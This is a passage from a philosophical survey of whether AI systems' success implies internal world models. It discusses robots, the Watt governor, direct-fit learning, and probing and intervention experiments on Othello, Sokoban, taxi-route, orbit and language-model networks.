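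A fielder can catch a ball without estimating where it will land. If the ball travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and there is no air resistance, then from the landing spot, the tangent of its angle above the horizon rises at a constant rate of about 0.33 per second. From a spot too close to the batter, the tangent rises at an increasing rate, and from a spot too far away, it rises at a decreasing rate. So a fielder who backs away when the rise speeds up and runs in when it slows down will end up in the right place. The fielder does have to register how the ball appears to move.

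### Vehicles, robots and a steam engine

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of toy vehicles. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) describes them as thought experiments about simple control systems with well-placed sensors and motors. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each rear wheel. The left sensor drives the right wheel, the right sensor drives the left wheel, and more light means more speed. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 8 and the right reads 4. The right wheel turns twice as fast as the left, and the vehicle curves towards the lamp. Once both sensors receive equal light, it drives straight ahead and hits the lamp. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away from the lamp.

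Each vehicle has only two wires connecting its sensors to its motors, though Braitenberg jokes that we would call the first aggressive and the second a coward. The first vehicle follows the lamp if someone moves it, but stops if someone switches the lamp off, because it has no record of where the lamp was.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real machines in a similar spirit at MIT. Earlier robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, used a camera to update an internal description of a room and then used that description to plan their movements. This worked for Shakey only in carefully lit rooms that were bare except for large painted blocks. Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot in an ordinary office should instead keep checking its sensors, because "the world is its own best model".

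His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting drinks cans without making maps or planning routes, though it appeared to do both. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and the parts of its control system sent each other no messages. One part drove the robot up to a can. The arm started to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers. While holding a can, Herbert followed different rules for turning at doorways, which took it back to where it had started. It did the same if a person put a can in its hand.

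Still, the gap between Herbert's fingers served as a memory. It differed between the outward and return journeys, and the robot's route depended on it. The use claim is therefore true of Herbert for one narrow fact, whether it had a can. Brooks could accept this, since he objected to complete, central models of the world and not to every internal state that tracks something. Toto, another of his group's robots, built a map of landmarks and used it to travel to places it could not currently sense.

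The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the argument further in 1995 using the example of James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. An engineer could have designed a device that measured the speed, compared it with a target and calculated a correction, but the governor does none of this.

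Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle and the speed continuously affect each other, and we can describe the whole process with equations without calling anything a representation. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information.

The physics supports Bechtel on both points. For light arms of length L turning steadily at ω radians per second, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

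cos θ = g / (ω²L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are 40 centimetres long, the angle is about 52° at 60 revolutions a minute and 63° at 70, so anyone could read the speed off the angle. And if someone propped the arms up at 63° while the engine was turning at 60, the valve would cut the steam as though the engine were going too fast. It is true that the arms lag behind when the speed changes, but a thermometer also takes time to settle.

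So the information claim and the use claim are both true of the governor, even though none of the theorems from control theory guarantees this. The internal model principle applies only to perfect control, and an engine with a governor runs slightly more slowly under a heavier load. Van Gelder can still say that the angle is only a causal relay, like the current in William Ramsey's smoke alarm.

*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that intuitions about a device as simple as the governor have had too much influence. It suggests comparing the mind to the MONIAC, a computer that used flowing water to model a national economy, and holds that we can't adequately explain systems of this kind without identifying representations. The MONIAC is a convincing example of representation without symbols, but its water represented money only because its designer and users treated it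 that way. So it doesn't help us decide whether the governor's arms represent anything regardless of how people treat them.

### Problems that need an internal stand-in

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out in 1994 that in examples of this sort, the thing the system responds to keeps affecting it while it acts, as the lamp, the can and the speed of the engine do. They called problems without such a constant signal "representation-hungry". These include problems about things that are absent, merely possible or abstract.

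A chickadee that flies back to seeds it hid last week is dealing with something absent, since nothing from the seeds reaches its senses when it sets off. A driver choosing between two bridges has to consider how long each journey would take, though she will make only one of them and the other can't affect her. Abstract properties cause a different difficulty. Someone who has to set aside everything in a house worth more than £100 might choose a violin, a rug and a stamp, which share no colour, shape or smell that a simple sensor could detect.

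Similarly, in the theorem by Richens and colleagues, success at long sequences of goals constrains individual transition probabilities, but success at immediate goals does not constrain any of them.

A system can sometimes do without an internal stand-in by leaving a mark in the world. Hikers build piles of stones so they don't have to remember the path, and Herbert's grip on the can served much the same purpose. The driver can't do this because she hasn't made the journey yet.

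Clark and Toribio's answer gives up part of premise 3. When the senses continuously supply everything relevant, even reliable success is poor evidence of an internal stand-in. Othello seems a harder case for the critics because whether a square is black or white is a fairly abstract property of a list of moves, though the network has the whole list for each prediction and so doesn't have to remember anything that has disappeared.

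### Direct fit

Most neural networks have no body, so their success can't depend on the kind of physical coupling that guides Herbert. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) offers another explanation of success without a model of the world. It argues that artificial networks and brains both succeed by adjusting enormous numbers of connections to fit enormous numbers of examples, and then handling each new case much like similar examples. The paper calls this direct fit and compares it to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without understanding anything.

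The argument for this view relies on the difference between interpolation, which estimates values between known examples, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. Suppose someone knows sin x at every tenth of a unit from −5 to 5 and joins the points with straight lines. The lines are never wrong by more than 0.00125, because the curve hardly bends between neighboring points. The person doesn't need to know that the points come from a sine function, and more points would make the lines more accurate. But extending the last line to x = 15 gives a prediction of about 1.4, and a sine is never greater than 1.

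Hasson and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights. They trained it on 10,000 points scattered around a sine curve between −5 and 5 and tested it from −15 to 15. It was accurate for new points inside the training range and failed outside it. They trained a second network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 hertz, leaving out 3 and 4 hertz. It could continue waves of 3 and 4 hertz, but not of 1, 2, 5 or 6 hertz.

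A system that had learned the sine rule would have passed all these tests, but the rule helps only if it continues to hold. In another experiment, the data followed a sine curve in the middle of the range and a randomly generated path on either side. After training on points from the whole range, the first network predicted new points well everywhere, while the sine rule would have failed on both sides. Hasson and colleagues think that the real world is more like this, and that with enough varied examples, few cases will fall outside the range those examples cover.

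Many training examples are not enough for a network to handle new cases. In a 2016 experiment, a network learned randomly assigned labels for almost every picture in its training set, but this did not help it label new pictures. When the same network was trained on correct labels, it could also label new pictures. The data made the difference, because interpolation works only if similar cases call for similar answers. Hasson and colleagues add that a network needs enough capacity, a suitable training objective and some pressure towards smooth or simple solutions.

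This leaves open what makes two cases similar. Their main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people and could then recognise people it had never seen. Each photograph consists of 145,200 numbers, so, as with Poldrack's cat, there are far too many possible pictures for FaceNet to have sampled them densely. Two photographs of one person in different light may also differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two people in the same light.

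FaceNet turns each photograph into 128 numbers, and it is trained so that pictures of the same person get similar sets of numbers. These numbers vary with whose face is in the picture, and FaceNet's answer depends on them. So the use claim is true of FaceNet, which Hasson and colleagues present as a model case of direct fit.

Hasson and colleagues call direct-fit networks "weakly representational", so their view is less opposed to internal representation than it first appears. They deny that the networks contain explicit rules for how the world produces the data. If something inside a network resembles such a rule, they expect that it is a by-product of the data and that the network does not use it to extrapolate. This is a serious objection to inferring from a network's success that it has learned the laws of its domain, but a much weaker objection to the claim that some of the network's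 states track the domain.

The prediction of failure outside the range of the data is also hard to test beyond simple cases. For a sine curve, the range is an interval on a line. The range is much less obvious for Othello, where the network played legally after an opening move that its training had excluded. A defender of direct fit could say that the later positions resembled familiar ones. Unless someone specifies in advance which cases are outside the range, a defender can attribute any success to interpolation.

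In 2020, Hasson and colleagues thought that direct fit could explain abilities such as recognising faces and speaking, but it seemed to them unable to explain the development of mathematics and logic. OpenAI's general-purpose model has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which counts against that limit. This result does not refute direct fit as a whole, because the researchers also expected better designs and broader data to extend what networks could do, and they left open how far human reasoning goes beyond direct fit.

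### Enactive criticism of current AI

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), critics of mainstream AI, also think a network's abilities end where its data does. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, they write that systems trained only by observation are competent "only as far as the world continues to behave like their data". Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper draws on enactivism, the view that perception is a skilled activity rather than the construction of an inner picture. On this view, seeing involves a practical grasp of how the scene shifts right when the eyes move left, for example.

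Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from a 2024 article by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict the sequence of colours perfectly. But it has learned nothing about how to change the sequence by pressing the button at a crossing, or about what to do when the light is broken.

Rafiee and Sutton also complain that most AI systems have no standards of their own. In supervised learning, people supply the correct answers, and they think language models likewise can't evaluate their output without an external signal. Reinforcement learning does better in their view, because the agent gathers its own data and learns from an action's results whether it was good. But people usually choose the reward, whereas an animal's standards come from its need to stay alive. Shea's theory is easier for a trained network to satisfy, because it allows standards to come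 from learning through feedback as well as from survival.

The complaint about external signals seems less persuasive for coding agents built from language models. An agent that runs its own program, reads the error message and fixes the bug depends on an external signal, but it gets that signal by acting, much as an animal does. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied, and acknowledge that they have not yet made their main concepts testable.

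Rafiee and Sutton's case against internal models is weaker than their case against learning only by observation. They argue that no internal model could capture the endless richness of the world, so an agent has to keep interacting with it. That is true, but premise 3 doesn't require a complete model. A pedestrian who knows that pressing the button will stop the traffic knows the effect of an action before taking it, and Richens and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a world model. Rafiee and Sutton themselves list world models among the methods that capture part of the connection between perception and action.

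## What experiments find inside trained networks

Neural networks are unusually easy to examine for internal states that track their domain, because researchers can record every number a network computes, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. Most of these experiments use small networks trained on games, routes or simulated planets, where researchers know exactly which facts a good internal state would have to match.

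### Reading the board off the Othello network

Li and colleagues used a small GPT network, the design behind many chatbots. Each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move in the list. They trained one copy on about 112,000 championship games between people, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the second copy's was illegal 0.01% of the time.

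They trained probes on the activations to look for the board. Each probe took the 512 numbers from one layer and classified a particular square as empty, black or white. Some probes were linear, which means they could only compute weighted sums of the numbers, and others were slightly larger and nonlinear. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
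|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A probe trained on the untrained network is wrong only 25.4% of the time, because even that network preserves some information about the moves. Training the network lowers the probe's error to 1.7%, which shows that training made the board far easier to read.

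The linear probes' poor results suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and these probes were right 99.6% of the time in the best layer.

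The first linear probes may have failed where these succeeded because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour even if the network encodes both perfectly. Discs cover about 47% of the squares, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours would be wrong about 24% of the time, which is roughly the error rate of the first linear probes.

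Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits Othello, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. The episode shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks information, since the researchers may have probed for the wrong property.

### What a successful probe needs

A successful probe supports only the information claim, and even that requires controls, because the probe may have computed the board itself. One control is to run the probe on the untrained network, where it should do nearly as well if it is doing all the computation. Researchers can also give the probe the network's raw input instead of its activations, or keep the probe too small for a complicated calculation.

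Another control is to scramble the task. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. New players learn patterns such as the "bridge", two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

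Researchers trained linear probes to detect nine meaningful board patterns from the activations of a network trained to play Hex. They then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. Probes did considerably better on the real boards, which suggests that the network had learned to pick out patterns that matter in the game.

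A probe may also detect a property close to the intended one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature (a direction in a network's activations) that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It could have been a feature for bridges in general or famous landmarks, so the researchers checked that it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

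None of these controls shows that a network uses the information it contains. Lovering and colleagues tried to test this with positions in which AlphaZero would lose unless it made the move that a pattern called for. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. But as they acknowledge, the opponent was always about to complete a winning chain, so AlphaZero might have succeeded just by blocking such chains. They also did not test whether changing the network's internal states would change its moves.

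Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, some with about 7 billion parameters, and did not use this kind of probe. With the full set of random games, every model's preferred next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves at once. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

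Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a simple mapping to align the internal states of one model with those of another. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, but that seems doubtful, because two networks could have similar states if both preserve the list of moves, without either computing the state of the board. The aligned models had also seen only 20,000 games each, and after that much training, models trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. More suggestively, in the examples they show, the models' internal code for a square was most similar to the code for a neighbouring square, although the training data did not state which squares were neighbours.

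### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues gave it an unfinished game and chose one square to change. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, then let the network finish its calculation. If the changed position had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

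The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if the edits had had no effect. The input was the same list of moves as before, so the change in behaviour must have come from the edited state.

The test was repeated with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors in predicting legal moves fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence because the network could not have memorised the right moves for positions that never occur. The probe doesn't seem to have supplied them either. Its training labels recorded which discs were on the board but not which moves were legal, so the network itself had to compute which moves the changed board allowed.

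Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. They added a fixed list of numbers to the activations to switch a disc from the opponent's to "mine" or the reverse, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the use claim is true of the Othello network.

The board is only the current position, but for Richens and colleagues a world model also covers what actions do. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network represents the effects of moves too. A linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had turned over, and when they removed this signal for one disc, the network's moves usually changed as if the disc had not turned. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a less complete effect than for the board itself.

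The network probably uses more than the board state to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, possibly because a cruder rule is often enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But edits to the network's internal board state still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses them together.

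Some successful edits are more informative than others. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but so extreme a change is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. The Othello edits are more convincing because they changed one fact, and the network's moves changed as the rules required.

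### Is the evidence from interventions circular?

Richens and colleagues object that evidence of this kind "risks circular reasoning". Researchers conclude that a network has a world model because its behaviour after an edit would be appropriate if the world had changed. But Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent must already have a causal model if it responds well to a wide enough range of changes. Assuming that a network will respond well is therefore close to assuming that it has a model.

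Li and colleagues tested whether the network responds well to changes instead of assuming it, so their argument is not circular. The network could have failed the test by continuing to play as if nothing had changed. If responding well to changes implies having a causal model, then observing such responses is good evidence of one. A pregnancy test relies on the same kind of inference, since it detects a hormone that comes with pregnancy.

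The objection is stronger when researchers generalise from their edits. Two thousand edits, each to a single square, don't show that the network would respond correctly to every possible change, and to suppose that it would is to assume the competence that the theorem requires. Failed edits are also hard to interpret, because a network might have an accurate model but plan badly with it. We can't infer from inappropriate behaviour that the model is missing unless we assume that the network would have used it well.

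Richens and colleagues also point out that people choose the labels used to train a probe, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe, or the two combined. The Othello results largely resolve this for the board, since the final linear probes are too simple to work out the position from a list of moves, and edits based on those probes change what the network does. The problem is more serious when a large probe succeeds and nobody has tried an intervention.

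### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The Othello network only had to predict legal moves, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had to solve Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, which can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, and its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

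The researchers guessed that the agent would encode, for each square, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Each layer of the agent has 32 numbers for every square of the maze. A linear probe that uses these 32 numbers to choose between the four directions and "never" has only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that were given the picture of the maze instead, so most of the computation needed to predict the pushes had happened inside the agent. Other probes could read the agent's own future path in the same way.

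When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the maze, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. Early in training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the same time as its plans became easy to read.

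To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They edited its states to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route 90% to 99% of the time when the routes were for the agent itself, and 56% to 81% of the time when they were for a box.

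A random disturbance might also make the agent leave the short route, so these figures need a comparison. Random edits of similar size worked about 30% of the time for the agent's own route and between 4% and 32% of the time for a box. These results varied widely, but the edits based on the probes clearly did better.

This is good evidence for the use claim as applied to something that hasn't happened yet. The picture of the maze doesn't directly show where a box will be ten moves later, so the plan is closer to Clark and Toribio's representation-hungry cases than to a thermostat's response to the current temperature. However, the agent's designers arranged its states in an eight-by-eight grid, like the maze. The match between positions in the network and squares in the maze therefore comes partly from them, as some of AlphaFold2's geometry came from its engineers. Bush and colleagues found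 signs of planning in another type of network and in another game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

Other experiments show that a network can perform almost perfectly without a coherent model of its domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east" or "north". The networks never saw a map, but they predicted a possible next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Probes suggested that their internal states also encoded the taxi's current location.

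The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the routes each network produced. The real street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of road between them. The reconstructed maps looked very different, with streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' ability to find routes broke down.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to explain how a system with a wrong model can still get nearly every step right. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. Suppose a program always picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game. If every possible combination of column heights is equally likely, the chance that no column is full is (1000/1001)^7, or about 99.3%. The program therefore makes a legal move in more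 than 99% of positions, even though it contains no information about the board.

Their own tests cover more than the next turn. A network with a good map should allow the same routes after any two sequences of turns that lead to the same intersection. If two sequences lead to different intersections, the network should distinguish them by identifying a route that is possible from one but not the other. That route may be several turns long, so a test of single turns could miss the difference.

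Checking whether the next turn is possible is like the ordinary test in the earlier Bayesian example, a test that shortcuts often pass, and detours are more like the harder test. The result doesn't conflict with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that do reasonably well at every goal in a broad class. A network that finds ordinary routes but fails at detours doesn't meet this condition.

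### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

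Researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its path. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces, but its predictions were poor. The formulas that the researchers fitted to these predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed from one data set to another.

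This test was perhaps a little unfair. The force on a planet is

F = GMm / r²

where G is a constant, M is the star's mass, m is the planet's mass and r is the distance between them. The planet's acceleration is F/m, or GM/r², so its path depends hardly at all on its own mass. A network could therefore predict orbits perfectly without any state that tracks m, and nobody can calculate the size of the force without m. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. The mass of any one planet is constant, so the force on it should still quadruple whenever its distance from the star halves.

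*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces did not emerge even when the researchers trained the network on 20 billion tokens, the units into which they divided the data, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause. It argues that the network's inductive biases guide which kind of model it learns, as Poldrack's account of learning would suggest. The biases of a generic network may not favor Newton's explanation over a large collection of patterns that predict the same orbits.

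Vafa and colleagues applied a related test to Othello. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few lists of moves, each given the label of the board it led to, and looked at how the network labelled other lists. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that generalises according to the board should give two lists the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and often different labels when they don't. The networks instead tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so they often treated two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves.

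### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method. Many neurons each make some answers more likely. One neuron, for example, favours "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies it as responding to results with a certain pattern of digits and to results from 4 to 6. But the ten numbers the neuron favours most also include 948 and 891, so the neuron would be a poor guide on its own.

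A model can combine many imprecise rules to produce a precise answer. Suppose it has to add 47 and 36. One group of neurons makes answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another makes answers that end in 3 more likely. Only 83 fits both, so the model gets the right answer without the carrying step that a child would use on paper.

This is evidence against the idea that a model must learn the usual procedure for addition to add correctly, but it is weaker evidence against the use claim. A group of neurons that responds when the answer is between 80 and 89 corresponds to a fact about the sum, and the model's output depends on those neurons. The heuristics may therefore be a collection of narrow states that each track part of the domain. They differ from recognizing a boat by the water around it, because the size of the sum and its last digit determine the answer in this example.

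### Partial models and imperfect tests

Much of the apparent conflict between these negative results and the positive ones arises because they concern models of different things. The taxi networks' states appeared to encode the current location, even though the networks did not have a coherent map of how locations connect. The taxi experiment therefore counts against inferring a complete model from success, but it does not show whether the networks used accurate information about where the taxi was.

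A network may also model its domain at a different level of detail from the one researchers test. An ellipse accurately describes an orbit, so a network state that tracked the ellipse's shape and drove the predictions would satisfy the use claim about orbits, even though it wouldn't model forces. This reply is reasonable as long as someone can say in advance what the network tracks. Otherwise, the claim that successful networks model *something* becomes trivial, which is the problem Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel faced with quasi-representation.

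Drawing a map from a network's routes can make the network look less accurate than it is. Suppose a taxi network suggests an impossible turn once in every 1,000 turns, and researchers collect routes with a million turns. If they drew a new street for each of the 1,000 or so impossible turns, the map could look strange even if the network was very accurate. The failure with detours is harder to dismiss, because it affected what the networks could do.

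Further training is also an indirect test of what a network already contains. The Othello network might use the board to work out the legal moves, and then generalise from the legal moves because they are easier to use in its last layers. If so, the results of the edits and the random-label test could both be correct. Vafa and colleagues can fairly reply that they want to know whether a model helps with new tasks. They found that networks that did better on their tests also adapted better to tasks that depend on the true state of the domain.

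*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that networks contain a mixture of mechanisms, from memorised fragments to compact general rules, and that we should ask which of them produces a particular success. The Othello network's late-game behaviour fits this view well. This view also implies that a finding about one task may not apply to another, even in the same network.

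The most important comparison for premise 3 is between the Othello and taxi networks. Both almost always produced a legal next step, but we have strong evidence only for the Othello network that it has a detailed internal state that behaves as the rules require when someone changes it. We could not have learned of this difference from their success rates alone.

| Study | Main evidence | What it supports |
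|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Othello | Probes read the board, and edits to it change the moves | Use claim about the current board |
| Nanda and colleagues, Othello | Simpler probes and edits work when discs are "mine" or "yours" | Use claim about the board and, less completely, about which discs have just turned over |
| Yuan and Søgaard, Othello | Different models have similar internal states | Information claim, but only weakly |
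| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | Probes detect useful patterns better than scrambled ones | Information claim; the tests of play suggest use but don't establish it |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Edits to a plan change the agent's route | Use claim about future moves and pushes |
| Vafa and colleagues, taxi routes | Turns are valid, but the map is incoherent and detours cause failures | Information claim about location; evidence against inferring a full map from success |
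| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | Orbits are accurate, but predicted forces are wrong | Evidence against inferring a Newtonian model from success |
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Many neurons each favour certain answers | Possibly the use claim about separate features of a sum; evidence against inferring a general procedure from success |

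## Whether the states of text-trained networks are about the world

Editing the board inside the Othello network shows that the network uses a state that matches the actual board, but it doesn't settle whether that state is about discs or only about lists of moves. The same question arises for language models, which people rely on for facts about the world even though many were trained only on text.

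In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the language model Llama-2 the names of nearly 40,000 places and recorded its activations at the end of each name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the probes' training. Plotted together, these predictions form a recognisable map of the world.

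Even if the model uses this map to answer questions about geography, the map's states could be about cities, about how people use city names, or about nothing.

### How much geography is in word statistics

People tend to describe neighbouring places with the same vocabulary, so records of which words occur together contain a good deal of geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers summarising which words each word tends to appear near. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the place names. Even so, linear probes on these vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the places' coordinates. For example, the names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", while the names of places further west had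 vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

Vectors built for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, explained 79%. The smallest Llama-2 model explained about 90% for the same places, and half of its predictions were within about 760 kilometres of the true position, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors. But much of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates for each place's country would explain 96%. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions were only weakly correlated with the true positions.

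*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. If a continuous variable drives how often words occur together, simple word vectors will encode that variable in a form a linear probe can read.

So a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has anything more than word associations. But this doesn't show that the map is about words. If a person learned geography entirely from books, we would still say that their beliefs were about places. Barenholtz also compares only what probes can read, not what the models use.

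### When a matching structure counts

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a structural correspondence between a model's states and the world would make those states about the world. For example, distances between activations may mirror distances between cities. One problem is that this match may be a side effect of matching word statistics. If the names of nearby cities occur in similar contexts, states that match those statistics will also roughly match the map.

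Like Shea, Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. First, later processing must respond to the relations between the states. If the colours of a person's neurons happened to mirror something in the person's surroundings, that correspondence would not meet this condition, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system's success must depend on how closely its states match the world.

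Williams finds some evidence for the first condition in a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model named Warsaw as the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to its activations. By adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China", the researchers could make it output "Beijing" instead. The method often only made the right capital more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment also tested capitals, not distances, so it doesn't show that a model is sensitive to the layout of Gurnee and Tegmark's map.

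The second condition is harder to meet for a model trained only on text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually answers in place of one of the people. It might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one. Bender and Koller think text-only language models are in the same position.

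### Success with words and success in the world

What counts as success partly determines whether a model's success depends on the world. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. A language model still says that the capital is Warsaw. The model has failed if its task is to answer truthfully, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write.

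On theories that base a system's task on its history, the answer depends on training. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely, so it reinforces common falsehoods just as it does common truths. On these theories, a model with only this training has the task of predicting text.

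A network trained only on text could still have states that are about the world. An accurate map might be a good way to predict what people write about cities. Williams suggests that a model could start from the true capitals and then change its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography. In that case, the match between the model's states and the world would help explain why it predicts text well. But the model could also rely directly on which names tend to occur together, and we could not tell from its success alone which method it used.

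Many models receive further training based on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that often include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score well with the second network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this training gives a model the function of producing true statements. On their view, a false answer is then a failure, even if it is what people would most probably write. Williams agrees that such feedback can change the task.

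One difficulty is that the feedback, like the pathologists' labels, depends directly on what people *believe* and only indirectly on the facts. Raters who had missed the news about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, so the facts still help to explain which answers training favoured. Another difficulty is that the feedback applies to whole answers, so a map-like state could survive from pre-training without the feedback having favoured it for matching the world.

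Acting in the world can provide a more direct test. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to turn a request for help with a spilled drink into steps such as finding a sponge. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that language models are now more often part of systems that use tools. Suppose a model plans delivery routes and is rewarded in training only when parcels arrive on time. If everyone writes that a bridge is open when it is closed, a model that relies on what people write will deliver late. Success depends on the roads themselves, so if the model's map explains that success, there is a good case that the map is about roads.

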